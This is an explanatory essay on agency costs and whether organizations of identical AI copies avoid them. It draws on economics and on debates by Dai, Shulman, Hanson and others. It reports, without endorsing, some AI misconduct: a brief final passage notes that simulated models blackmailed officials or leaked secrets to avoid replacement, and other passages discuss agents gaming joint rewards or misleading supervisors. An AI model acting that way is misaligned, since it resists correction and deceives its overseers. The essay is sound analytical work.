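# Agency costs in human organizations and whether identical AI copies escape them

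## What are agency costs, and what would an organization of AI copies be?

Agency costs are what an organization loses because the people who work in it have their own interests. These losses include idle hours when nobody is watching, reports that make their author look good, and money spent on supervisors, audits and contracts to limit such behavior. Economists developed the concept for human firms in the 1970s. It is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a developer can run many copies of one AI model at the same time, and several writers expect an organization staffed by such copies to escape most agency costs.

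### A shop and its manager

Suppose a woman owns a shop in another town and hires a manager to run it. Economists call her the principal, the party who delegates a task, and the manager the agent, the party who carries it out. She wants profit. The manager also wants the shop to do well, to some extent, but would like to be home by six and prefers to buy from a supplier who is a friend.

Much of what the manager does is out of the owner's sight. Economists call these unseen choices hidden actions, and the usual example is effort. The owner cannot infer the manager's effort from sales alone, because sales also depend on the weather and on the shop across the road. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *The Economics of Agency* (1984), treated this uncertainty as part of the problem, because if the agent's action alone determined the outcome, the principal could infer the action from the outcome.

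The manager also learns things that the owner does not know, such as how many customers leave because the shop does not stock their size. This is hidden information if the manager may gain by keeping quiet about it. The owner can then see everything the manager does and still be unable to judge whether it was right. Arrow's example is the production unit in a decentralized socialist economy, which knew its own capacity better than the planners did and had reason to understate it, since a low target is easier to meet. A shop manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has the same reason to forecast low.

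Textbooks often call the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection. Arrow preferred plainer names because the textbook terms come from insurance and fit only special cases. Moral hazard, for instance, originally referred to the carelessness, or even arson, that fire insurance can encourage.

Being far away would cost the owner much less if the manager wanted exactly what she wants. In 1973 Stephen Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, gave a condition under which their choices coincide. Let *w* be what the agent's choice brings in and *f* the agent's fee, which depends on *w*, so that the principal keeps *w* − *f*. Write *U* for the value the principal puts on an amount of money and *G* for the value the agent puts on it. The condition is

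*U*(*w* − *f*) = *a* · *G*(*f*) + *b*, with *a* greater than zero.

One side is then a rescaling of the other, so the option the agent expects to like best is also best for the principal. Suppose the owner and manager care only about their average earnings, and the manager gets a salary *s* plus a tenth of *w*, the amount the shop brings in, so that *f* = *s* + 0.1*w*. The owner keeps 0.9*w* − *s*, which equals 9*f* − 10*s*. The condition holds, so the manager will order the stock the owner would have ordered, even if nobody checks.

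Ross's result depends on the assumption that the agent's act matters to the two parties only through the money it brings in. That isn't true in real shops, where a manager who stays open late also loses an evening. If the extra hours bring in $100 and the manager would pay $30 to avoid them, the two together gain from staying open. But the manager's tenth is only $10, so the manager closes the shop at six.

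### Jensen and Meckling's definition

The standard definition of agency cost comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, which Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, describes as the most highly cited paper in financial economics. An agency relationship, on their account, is a contract by which one party engages another to do something for it and hands over some of the decisions. The cost of the relationship is the sum of three amounts:

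- **Monitoring expenditures** are what the principal spends to keep the agent's conduct in line. The term covers more than watching: budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules all count.
- **Bonding expenditures** are what the agent spends on assurances, either to guarantee that certain harmful acts will not happen or to make sure that the principal gets compensation if they do.
- **The residual loss** is what the principal still loses, in money terms, because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have been best for the principal.

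Some invented figures show how the amounts add up. The shop would earn the owner $100,000 a year if the manager's wishes matched hers exactly. The actual manager closes early and overpays the friend, which costs the owner $30,000 a year if nobody checks on him. A yearly stock count by an outside firm costs $6,000 and cuts the loss to $9,000, because the manager knows what the count would reveal. A second count would cost another $6,000 and save only $2,000 more. The manager pays $1,000 for an insurance policy that repays the owner if cash goes missing.

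| Stock counts per year | Monitoring | Bonding | Residual loss | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $30,000 | $31,000 |
| One | $6,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $16,000 |
| Two | $12,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 | $20,000 |

A sensible owner pays for one count and accepts the $9,000 loss. Jensen and Meckling similarly argue that a corporation can fall short of its greatest possible value and still be efficient, because closing the gap would cost more than the gap itself. Agency costs are also hard to measure because some of them are never recorded. The owner has receipts for the $7,000 of spending, but the $9,000 is mostly sales that never happened, which don't appear in the books.

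Jensen and Meckling analyzed only the owners and top managers of corporations, but they thought the same problem arose at every level of management, and in universities, cooperatives, unions and government offices. They argued that any cooperative effort has agency costs, even one without a clear principal, and gave the co-authoring of their paper as an example. If two sisters own the shop jointly and split the profit, neither is the other's boss, yet each gains by leaving the late shift to the other. So an organization of AI copies would not escape agency costs merely because it had no hierarchy.

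### Losses that loyalty does not cure

Suppose now that the manager cares only about the owner's profit, but orders forty winter coats without knowing that the owner bought forty from a wholesaler the day before. The shop loses $3,000 on the surplus. A phone call would have prevented this loss, but an audit or a bonus would not have. This is a coordination cost, which comes from imperfect communication, knowledge or planning and would exist even if everyone wanted the same thing.

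Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, divide the economics of organizations along this line. One body of work is about how to motivate people whose objectives differ. The other, which they call less developed, is about people who share a purpose but still have to spend time and energy exchanging information and making joint decisions. Its oldest branch is team theory, the study of organizations whose members have one goal but different information.

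A thought experiment separates agency costs from coordination costs. In it, the owner replaces the manager with someone who has the same skills and information but ranks every outcome exactly as the owner does. The loss that disappears was an agency cost, and the rest is a coordination cost.

The headings in a firm's accounts do not separate agency costs from other costs. The stock count deters favors to friends, but it also tells the owner what to reorder, and she might pay for a cheaper version of it even if she trusted the manager completely. Weekly meetings with a supervisor also serve both to check work and to share news. The total pay of supervisors and auditors is therefore a poor measure of agency costs, because it includes some spending that would continue even if everyone had the same goals, and it leaves out the residual loss entirely.

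The two kinds of failure can also look alike from outside. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) sorts organizational disasters by whether people did not want to act together or did not know how. In both groups, information fails to get through. In the paper's example of a London trading scandal, the obstacle was a cover-up by people with something to hide. In some mergers, it was the two firms' incompatible internal languages. Shared goals would have helped in the first case but not in the second.

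*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's three components of agency costs to AI systems, but defines agency costs more broadly, as arising whenever the agent's interests *or information* differ from the principal's. This definition includes losses from incomplete instructions and losses from an AI system's reliance on a vendor's web page that its principal never saw. Under this definition, copies could never escape agency costs, because no two copies have quite the same information. Under the narrower definition, which counts only divergent interests, it is an open question whether copies escape them.

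### What a copy is

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to a given text. Developers call a model an AI agent when they let it act by running programs, searching files or sending messages. This use of "agent" does not imply a principal or a conflict of interest.

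A copy is one running instance of a set of weights, which can run on many machines at once. Every copy has the same weights but its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and messages it has received and the text it has produced so far. How much two copies have in common at the start depends on what the developer duplicates. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes copying the weights alone, copying them with the system prompt (the standing instructions), and copying the entire conversation so far. Even in the last case, the two contexts begin to differ with the first new message.

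Small organizations of this kind already exist. Anthropic offers programmers an experimental feature in which one running instance of its model Claude leads a team of others. The leader divides the work, and each teammate gets its own task and context. Teammates load the same project files and a starting instruction from the leader, but not the leader's conversation with the user. If the user told the leader that the payment code must not change, a teammate has that information only if the leader passes it on or a project file contains it. By default all of them run on the leader's model, but the user can choose other models, so not every team consists of copies.

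This arrangement has coordination costs. Two teammates may try to claim the same task at once, so the software locks the task file while one of them claims it. Anthropic warns of coordination overhead and recommends a single instance for work in which each step depends on the one before. The software also includes something close to monitoring. It does not accept one instance's report that the user has approved an action, and in one mode an automatic filter reviews every message between teammates before delivery.

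A full organization of copies would extend this to the work of a whole firm. In a chain of a thousand shops, for example, a separate copy might manage each branch while another acts for head office. The copy at the harbor branch would have read the harbor customers' complaints, but the copy at head office would not. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, observe that separate contexts give each AI subordinate private information in this way. In their view, this creates an agency problem only when goals also conflict, because a subordinate whose goals match its supervisor's will report truthfully.

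Identical weights do not guarantee that copies have the same knowledge or interests. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes instances that share skills, temperament and values but are unaware of one another, and notes that simultaneous instances can hold contradictory beliefs. Arbel and colleagues say that a cluster of copies may share all its goals, have competing goals, or have a mixture of the two. Identical copies can compete because a goal can refer to whoever holds it. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, a thousand identical managers are rivals if each wants its own branch to have the highest sales.

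Models also don't automatically treat an identical copy as themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five openly available models that another deployment had the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of responses said it was. Hao and Ho then trained versions of the models on 1,200 short dialogues in which "I" meant the weights, and the figure rose to 70%. In versions trained on dialogues in which "I" meant a single running process, it was zero. A model could still share a copy's interests without identifying with it, just as people work loyally for teams without mistaking their colleagues for themselves. But the copy's weights matched the model's in every scenario, and the answer depended on what training had taught the model about the word "I".

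Whether an organization of copies would outperform a human firm therefore depends on three questions. Which losses in human organizations come from divergent interests rather than from the difficulty of coordinating? Which of those losses would persist among copies, given the goals copies are likely to have? And how large are they as a share of what firms produce?

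## Why do some writers expect copies to escape agency costs?

The argument is older than large language models. Its fullest statement comes from Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Large organizations have advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more output.
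2. Human firms nevertheless stop growing at some size, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number.
3. Most of that cost comes from differences in what people want.
4. Copies of one AI can all want the same thing, and can go on wanting it while they do different jobs.
5. Making the copies alike and keeping them alike costs less than it saves.
6. Therefore an organization of copies would avoid most of what holds human firms back, and would grow larger and work better than any of them.

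Dai's conclusion depends on an unstated fifth premise, that making the copies alike and keeping them alike costs less than the agency costs that shared goals remove. Otherwise, there would be no net saving even if shared goals removed every agency cost.

Dai had worked out part of this eleven years earlier in *trade or merge?* (2008), which compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side hides what it knows. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which continue for as long as the merged company exists. Two AIs could do better by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, giving it everything they own, and checking its goal once, during construction. Dai returned to merging in another 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate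 at low cost*, before noticing that copies of a single AI could get the same benefit without merging.

### Tested loyalty in copied brains

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses a different technology, software models of human brains that are accurate enough to do a person's job. These emulations would also inherit human self-interest, so copying alone would not remove conflict. For example, an emulated accountant might well object to being switched off when the accounts are finished.

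Shulman therefore described a procedure for producing loyal workers. An employer saves the state of an emulation whose motives seem right. Every copy started from that state begins with the same motives, so the employer can examine some copies exhaustively and apply the results to the rest. The examination includes psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. The employer then starts as many copies as it needs. Experience might change a copy's values, so each one works for a short period and consents to deletion, and a fresh copy from the same saved state replaces it.

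No human employer can do this. The shop owner could leave the till unlocked to see whether her manager steals, but he would soon catch on, and a manager who passes the test in March may be in debt by June and have a new reason to steal. If she had a saved state of the manager, she could run the test on a thousand copies with no memory of earlier trials, then employ copies from that same state for as long as she liked. The tests would still be a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense, but she could spread the cost of one set over every copy she used.

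The procedure depends on workers who accept deletion, and Shulman gave reasons to expect that some would. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might think that being deleted, while a copy saved the night before carries on, is no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, it does best when each copy cares about the other as much as about itself.

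Shulman used the term "superorganisms" for groups of emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and expected competition to favor them. Cheap copying would push wages down toward the price of computing, and then even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

Most of the productivity gains on Shulman's list, however, have little to do with shirking or lying. An employer could save an emulation's state when it is most alert and start a fresh copy from it for every short task, which might multiply output severalfold on work that takes under an hour. The employer could also train thousands of copies by different methods, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. These gains come from copying, and they depend on loyalty mainly because the copies have to tolerate being deleted.

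### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, who had also written about economies of emulations, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much". He argued that many other things affect coordination, and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". The shop's duplicate order of winter coats is a small example.

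Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains on Shulman's list at little expense. An emulation could agree, before anyone starts it, that its life will begin with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its own expenses. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other emulations, so enforcing the same rights among copies of one emulation would add little expense.

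Contracts of this kind work well for deletion and limits on copying, because an outsider can verify both. They work much less well against hidden actions and hidden information. The shop owner, for example, still loses money despite a contract and a yearly stock count. Few of the gains on Shulman's list came from avoiding these two problems, so Hanson had little need to address such gains, but Dai later built an argument on them.

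Hanson's other main objection is that using a single template limits specialization and learning. The emulation that is best at an average of all tasks may be much worse at each task than the best emulation for that task. If every shop manager starts from the same saved state and lasts a day, what the harbor manager learns about harbor customers survives only in written notes. Managers who last longer can adapt to their branches, but there may be no easy way to merge their separate adaptations into one mind, and innovation suffers. Their values may also change along with their skills. Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured values as a small file that every part of a large mind could share without using extra resources. He thought it far from obvious that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind, and finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources.

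In a related argument, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single titanic machine mind "almost certainly wrong" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that effective groups depend on specialization and structured disagreement. A workforce started from one saved state would have to be given both.

Hanson also pointed to history, where successful organisms and organizations have often enforced a good deal of loyalty within a brain, a team or a firm, but much less across a species or a nation. He conceded that when an efficient workforce consists of copies of one intensively trained emulation, the copies will agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. He saw no reason for this effect to extend to much larger scales.

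### An AI with loyal parts

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the argument from brain emulations to AI systems in general. Bostrom was asking whether one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Projects run by humans lose some of the benefits of size to bureaucracy and agency problems, and they have trouble keeping trade secrets. The parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole, so the system could avoid "a sizeable chunk" of these inefficiencies. It would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe, which would make secret long-term plans easier to carry out.

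Bostrom defines a superorganism as a group whose members are all fully committed to a common goal. Copying a single original is one way to create such a group. Members could also train for different occupations, one copy learning accounting and another electrical engineering, which would give the group varied skills though not varied talents. This answers part of Hanson's objection to the single template. But the argument depends on someone being able to build many agents with the same goal and keep that goal intact through their training. Bostrom's "need not" is a claim about what is possible.

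### Asking for the truth

Dai's 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, went further than Bostrom on the economics, although a commenter later pointed out that Bostrom's book had made many of the same points. Dai imagined a company in which every worker is an AI "intent-aligned" to the chief executive, meaning that it tries to do what the chief executive wants. Dai argued that such a company would eliminate "almost all" of its internal coordination costs, including the costs of monitoring and auditing, of efforts to prove one's quality, and of deals that fall through because one side knows more than the other.

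One gain from size that Dai mentions comes from mergers between monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company is the only maker of boat engines and another is the only maker of boats. An engine costs $1,000 to make and sells for $1,500. The engine for one small boat is worth only $1,200 to the boatbuilder, so it doesn't build the boat, and the two companies together forgo $200. If they merge, the engine division can charge the boat division what the engine costs to make, and the boat is worth building. But in a human company, the head of the engine division may earn a bonus on the division's profit, and so has a reason to overstate the cost. An AI copy running the engine division would have no such reason if it shared a goal with the copy running the boat division. Dai could see no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not control an entire economy, and thought it plausible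 that some governments would nationalize their industries to try it.

Dai also discussed Shulman's paper in a comment written after the post, arguing that superorganisms made of emulations probably could not grow as large as those made of AI. An employer who picks the best emulation for each task would have many emulations with different values, whereas copies of an AI could each specialize and "probably still maintain value alignment". Dai gave no evidence for this, and whether it is true depends largely on how the copies specialize. Copies that specialize by reading different documents keep the same weights. Further training changes the weights, so the specialists would no longer be exact copies, and someone would have to check whether they still had the same goals.

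### Dai and Shah on large companies

In a comment on Dai's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument "quite compelling", provided that developers can build human-level AI that is aligned in Dai's sense. But he noted that removing principal-agent problems would not remove problems of information asymmetry. He also thought the argument would fail for a collection of separate AI services, each optimized for its own task, because those services could have principal-agent problems with one another.

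Dai agreed about the separate services, but replied that the two of them meant different things by asymmetric information. In economics, the phrase covers cases where people with different values cannot simply ask each other for the truth. A monopolist who knew what each buyer would pay could charge a penny less than that, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But buyers who know this will all name a low figure, so the monopolist sets one price for everyone and loses some sales. Copies of one AI have the same values, or at least much closer values than different people do, so they "can just ask each other". Moving information between copies would still take some resources, but Dai expected this to be a much smaller problem.

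Shah was not sure that it would be smaller. At large companies, he had found the company's plan, to the extent that it had one, too large and complex to understand easily. He had not felt misaligned with the company. He suggested that working without fully understanding the plan might be the most efficient approach even when everyone is aligned, because explaining all of it to everyone would take too much effort. If so, the trouble he had seen was a coordination cost, and an organization of copies would have it too.

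To answer this, Dai borrowed a thought experiment from Hanson. *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* compares a dozen independent firms with the same dozen units as divisions of one company. Each division keeps its own accounts, and its manager has the same incentives as the head of an independent firm. The chief executive mostly leaves the divisions alone and looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Such a company should do at least as well as the separate firms, yet profit data suggest that the largest real firms would do better if they split up. Hanson considered whether companies are unable to reproduce the conditions of independence or their leaders choose not to. He found the second explanation more plausible, since a chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has less to do and less claim to high pay.

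If that explanation is right, the obstacle is itself an agency problem. Dai argued that a company with aligned managers could adopt the divisional form and keep gaining as it grew, without workers in one division having to understand the plan for the whole. The reply shows that complexity need not make a merged company worse than separate ones, but not that the merged company would be much better, because the more the divisions act together, the more of each other's plans they have to understand. Hanson's post also lists four causes of trouble in large firms from the economist Oliver Williamson. The first, that employees often struggle to understand the purpose of what the firm does, is close to Shah's complaint.

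Shah raised another difficulty, which is that divisions of one company survive or fail together, so their survival doesn't show which of them are good at their work, as it does for independent firms. He guessed that the effect was small. Dai answered that a company can keep separate accounts for each division and close one that loses money, although it may be hard to judge how much that division helps the others. Shah accepted the point but said he had pictured each division becoming a monopoly in its own area, leaving the company with no alternative supplier if the division became inefficient. He was not certain that this would happen.

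By then Shah had moved toward Dai's view on the main question. Dai had pointed him to *Firm Inefficiency*, Hanson's list of wasteful habits in firms, most of which seemed to Dai to come from differences in values. Shah wrote that he was now more convinced that principal-agent issues are "significantly larger than other issues". But the list doesn't estimate how much waste each habit causes, so it is modest evidence for Shah's conclusion.

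Dai admitted that he still had a doubt. Hanson had told Shulman that many factors other than values influence coordination. Dai looked for anywhere Hanson had listed these factors but found nothing, and Hanson did not answer when Dai asked him.

The two also disagreed about politics. Shah expected antitrust laws and voters to keep companies from absorbing the economy. He worried more about a government gaining that much power while its people lost control of it. Dai expected rivalry between countries to weaken resistance to such concentration, because a country that held out would fall behind. Shah doubted that countries compete on economic efficiency in a way that eliminates the losers, though he granted that direct military competition would create the pressure Dai described. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and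 said this was a reason to be cautious about theoretical predictions, including his own.

### A firm run by copies of its chief executive

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes such an organization, though he says he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. He imagines an AI counterpart of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Copies of it replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review its code, answer its customers and conduct its negotiations. A central version, "mega-Sundar", learns from everything the others see. Patel writes that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem in which employees pursue something other than Google's profit or lack the judgment to see what matters most.

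That sentence combines two gains, greater skill and fewer conflicts of interest. An employee with poor judgment may be perfectly loyal, and replacing that employee with a better one adds skill without removing any conflict of interest. To separate the gains in Patel's essay, it helps to ask whether a company of completely loyal humans would have the same advantage.

| Gain in Patel's essay | Where it comes from | Would loyal humans provide it? |
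|---|---|---|
| Managers who pursue the firm's profit | End of agency problems | Yes |
| Thousands of workers as able as the best engineer | Copying skill | No |
| Very deep training, with the cost spread over all copies | Copying skill | No |
| A successful team reproduced for a thousand projects | Copying skill | No |
| A central AI that learns from every copy's work | Merging knowledge | No |
| Almost no miscommunication between copies | Merging knowledge | No |
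| Enormous computing power for the most important decisions | Scale | No |

Only the first gain is an escape from agency costs. Patel gives it a few lines, but gives copying, merging and scale a section each. Agency costs and coordination costs overlap most in reports to the chief executive. Patel observes that a human chief executive sees only filtered reports, and attributes this to the limits of one person's attention. Some of the filtering in real companies is also deliberate, so a central AI that saw the original records would reduce both kinds of cost.

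Patel expects firms to become much larger, though not necessarily to merge into one. A company's internal planning can drift from what customers want, and market profits and losses correct that drift. This resembles Shah's point about divisions that no longer face separate tests of survival. Patel adds in a footnote that the principal-agent problem between the firm's leadership and its outside shareholders would worsen.

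### Disagreements of fact and of magnitude

None of these writers denies that human organizations lose something because their members want different things, or that shared values would help. Much of their disagreement is about how much they would help. Dai expects alignment to remove almost all internal coordination costs, Bostrom expected an AI to avoid a sizeable part of the inefficiency, and Hanson thought the improvement might be slight. They also differ on how large the resulting organizations would be. Hanson said "somewhat larger" than today's, while Dai could imagine one AI running everything. No one in the debate offers a measurement, and without one a reasonable person could change their view considerably, as Shah did.

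Other disagreements concern how minds and firms work, and better estimates of the losses would not settle them. Hanson believes that contracts can secure most of the gains Shulman attributes to loyalty. He also doubts that an organization can hold values fixed while its members adapt to different work. Dai thinks an AI could probably do this, while the employer Shulman describes avoids the problem by deleting each copy before it changes much. Researchers could test whether values stay fixed by training copies of one model for different jobs and comparing their goals afterwards.

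The writers also differ on where the common goal comes from. In Shulman's account the employer has to select for it, and in Bostrom's the designers have to build it in. Dai, replying to Shah, infers it from the AIs being copies of a single AI, which "all have the same values". But agents can have the same values without sharing a goal, as with the thousand identical managers who compete for the highest sales and each have a reason to mislead head office.

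## When do identical copies have the same interests?

Two identical people are swimming toward a lifeboat with one seat left. Both would state their wish in the same words, "I want to be saved," but only one can have the seat. If both wanted the seat to go to the ship's doctor, their wishes would not conflict.

Identical copies can have conflicting interests when their goals are self-regarding. If two copies each have the goal "I get the seat", they want different outcomes. A shared goal ranks outcomes the same way for every holder. One way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to state the goal without "I" or "my" and see whether both holders still want the same thing. Identical weights guarantee at most that two copies would describe their goals in the same words, and different instructions can make even those descriptions differ.

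### One decision under three kinds of goal

Suppose two copies of a model each manage one branch of a chain of shops, one at the harbor and the other on the hill. Each branch has a crate of goods that would sell better in the other branch. Sending a crate costs the sender's branch $2,000 in profit and earns the other branch $5,000. The copies decide at the same time, without consulting each other. The table gives the change in each branch's profit, in thousands of dollars, with the harbor branch first.

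| | Hill copy sends | Hill copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Harbor copy sends** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Harbor copy keeps** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the copies share the goal of raising the chain's total profit, only the sum in each cell matters to them. Whatever the hill copy does, the harbor copy adds $3,000 to the total by sending its crate. The same is true for the hill copy, so both send and the chain gains $6,000.

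Both copies could instead have the same self-regarding goal, "my branch should earn as much as possible". If the hill copy sends its crate, the harbor branch earns $5,000 by keeping its own and only $3,000 by sending it. If the hill copy keeps its crate, the harbor branch earns nothing by keeping its own and loses $2,000 by sending it. Keeping is better for the harbor branch either way, and the hill copy faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both copies keep their crates and earn nothing, although each branch would have earned $3,000 if both had sent them.

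Identical copies should arguably expect each other to choose alike. Either both would then send or both would keep, and each copy prefers that both send. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to send, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. The reasoning also works only when the copies face mirror-image situations. If only the harbor branch has a crate to spare, the harbor copy loses $2,000 by sending it and gets nothing back. In the lifeboat case, choosing alike doesn't help, because either both people grab the seat or both hold back and leave it empty.

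Copies can also conflict without caring about themselves. Suppose head office tells the harbor copy to maximize the chain's profit and the hill copy to keep the hill branch's freight bill as low as possible. Freight, which the table leaves out, costs $200 a crate. The harbor copy sends its crate, but the hill copy keeps its own, saving $200 in freight and costing the chain $3,000. These goals come from the copies' roles, so swapping their instructions would also swap their behavior.

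Current systems assign roles in much this way. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between AI agents, each sub-agent has its own instructions and a restricted set of tools. The research system in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) changes an agent's instructions and tools with each assignment, so one long-running agent may browse the web and then review another agent's work. But a copy can take on a role and still keep the shared goal. A copy that understands the freight limit as a means to the chain's profit would ask for an exception when $200 of freight could earn $3,000. Whether a real copy would ask depends largely on its training.

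### Rewarding each copy or the whole team

Developers shape a model's behavior partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model gives the result a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When several copies work together, the developer must choose between rewarding each copy for its own output and rewarding all of them for the joint result.

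The crates show why this choice matters. Write *s* = 1 for a copy that sends its crate and *s* = 0 for one that keeps it. The change in a branch's profit, in thousands of dollars, is then

5 · *s*(other copy) − 2 · *s*(own copy).

If each copy is rewarded for its own branch's profit, sending always lowers its reward by 2, so training makes sending rarer. If each is rewarded for the chain's total profit, sending always raises its reward by 3, so training makes sending more common. Training can therefore make the copies rivals even though both run on the same weights throughout.

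OpenAI used a mixture of the two rewards for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, five networks with identical weights each controlled one character on a team. Winning earned a reward for all five characters, while picking up gold earned one only for the character that got it. A setting called team spirit, written *τ*, determined how much of these rewards the characters shared:

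*r* = (1 − *τ*) · *ρ* + *τ* · (team average of *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is what a character itself earned and *r* is the reward used in training. At *τ* = 0 each character kept its own earnings, and at *τ* = 1 all five split everything equally. With two shops, sending a crate changes the sender's own earnings by −2 and the average by +1.5, so it raises the sender's reward only if *τ* is above 4/7 (about 0.57). OpenAI ultimately wanted *τ* = 1, but found that a lower value early in training gave each character a clearer signal about its own fighting skills.

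A reward does not fully determine which goal a model learns. When a model trains alone on ratings of its own answers, the goals "the task goes well" and "my answer gets a high rating" usually lead to the same behavior, so the model could learn either one. The difference could first matter when a developer runs many copies together. The essay *AGIs as collectives* describes a group of AIs that may start out identical but are then improved individually through training. They cooperate because it fits their own incentives, and they may have different goals. A joint reward makes a shared goal more likely, though it may not be the goal the developer intended. For example, copies that all aim for a high team score share a goal even if the score is a poor measure of the work.

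### The difficulty of assigning credit

The main drawback of a joint reward is that it does not show which agent earned it. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in which a "Thinker" drafts the reasoning and a "Solver" gives the final answer. Under a joint reward both get the same score, even though in some pairs the Solver does better alone. Training can then reinforce a Thinker that contributes nothing. Researchers call such team members lazy agents, and *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes them as a persistent problem in teams of language models and in older systems.

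A lazy agent resembles a human free rider, but the cause may be different. A human free rider prefers leisure to the team's success, while a lazy agent may have no such preference, because training can reinforce its idleness whenever its teammates succeed. Training can also discourage an agent from learning. In an example from *AGIs as collectives*, an agent that starts to learn a new skill disrupts its teammates, the team's reward falls, and the agent learns to stop trying.

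Rating each agent's own work gives individual credit, but it can create the same conflict as rewarding each shop copy for its own branch's profit. Another option is to reward each agent for its marginal contribution, which is the joint result minus the result the team would have had without that agent. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) calls these difference rewards. They give individual credit without creating this conflict, because an agent cannot change the amount subtracted, so it can raise its reward only by improving the joint result. The harbor copy would get 3 for sending its crate and 0 for keeping it.

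Li and colleagues applied this idea to the Thinker by comparing the pair's answer with one the Solver produced alone. In their main comparison, on a standard set of 500 math problems, the method beat a joint reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. On other problem sets it sometimes did worse, and it used extra computation. They also had the two agents score themselves and each other, and based a small part of the reward on these scores. An agent that expects the answer to be right then gains by claiming more of the credit and leaving its partner less.

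The report on *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes one way to deal with the credit problem. Because a correct final answer does not show that every sub-agent did its job well, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, which divides up the work, and left the sub-agents' weights unchanged. The orchestrator at first earned a bonus for starting sub-agents. That bonus alone would have encouraged it to start many without dividing the work usefully, much as a manager might hire unneeded staff, so Moonshot added a second bonus for completed subtasks. It reduced both bonuses to zero as training went on.

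*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the leader and the sub-agents together on one set of weights. The leader gets the team's reward, but a judge helps set each sub-agent's reward, because a useful report can be part of a failed attempt. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives every agent the same collective reward and no individual credit. It notes that in the video game StarCraft, agents with shared weights and only a team reward had already matched teams trained with more elaborate methods of assigning credit. So developers can sometimes keep a joint reward despite the credit problem.

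Zhang's (2026) survey of this research, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found that the larger systems usually combine several kinds of reward. Public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did not disclose whether their training rewards coordination, so outsiders cannot infer from the published training methods whether copies in those products share a goal.

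### Evidence of conflict between copies

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a supervising model and its sub-agents as a principal and its agents, because their contexts are private and their goals may diverge.

There is a strong case that identical copies also have private information. A supervisor can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it cannot take in everything its many sub-agents have read. Models also tend to lose information in long contexts, and sub-agents may not reveal their reasoning. A supervisor that did examine everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating. *MS-Eval* even counts separate contexts as an advantage, because they keep the leader's context free of details that could worsen its decisions.

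The evidence that goals differ is much weaker for copies. Most of the experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite set a model against a company, its developers or its users. In simulations by Anthropic, for example, some models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the most studied case has a human principal, and call their discussion of models supervising other models "forward-looking".

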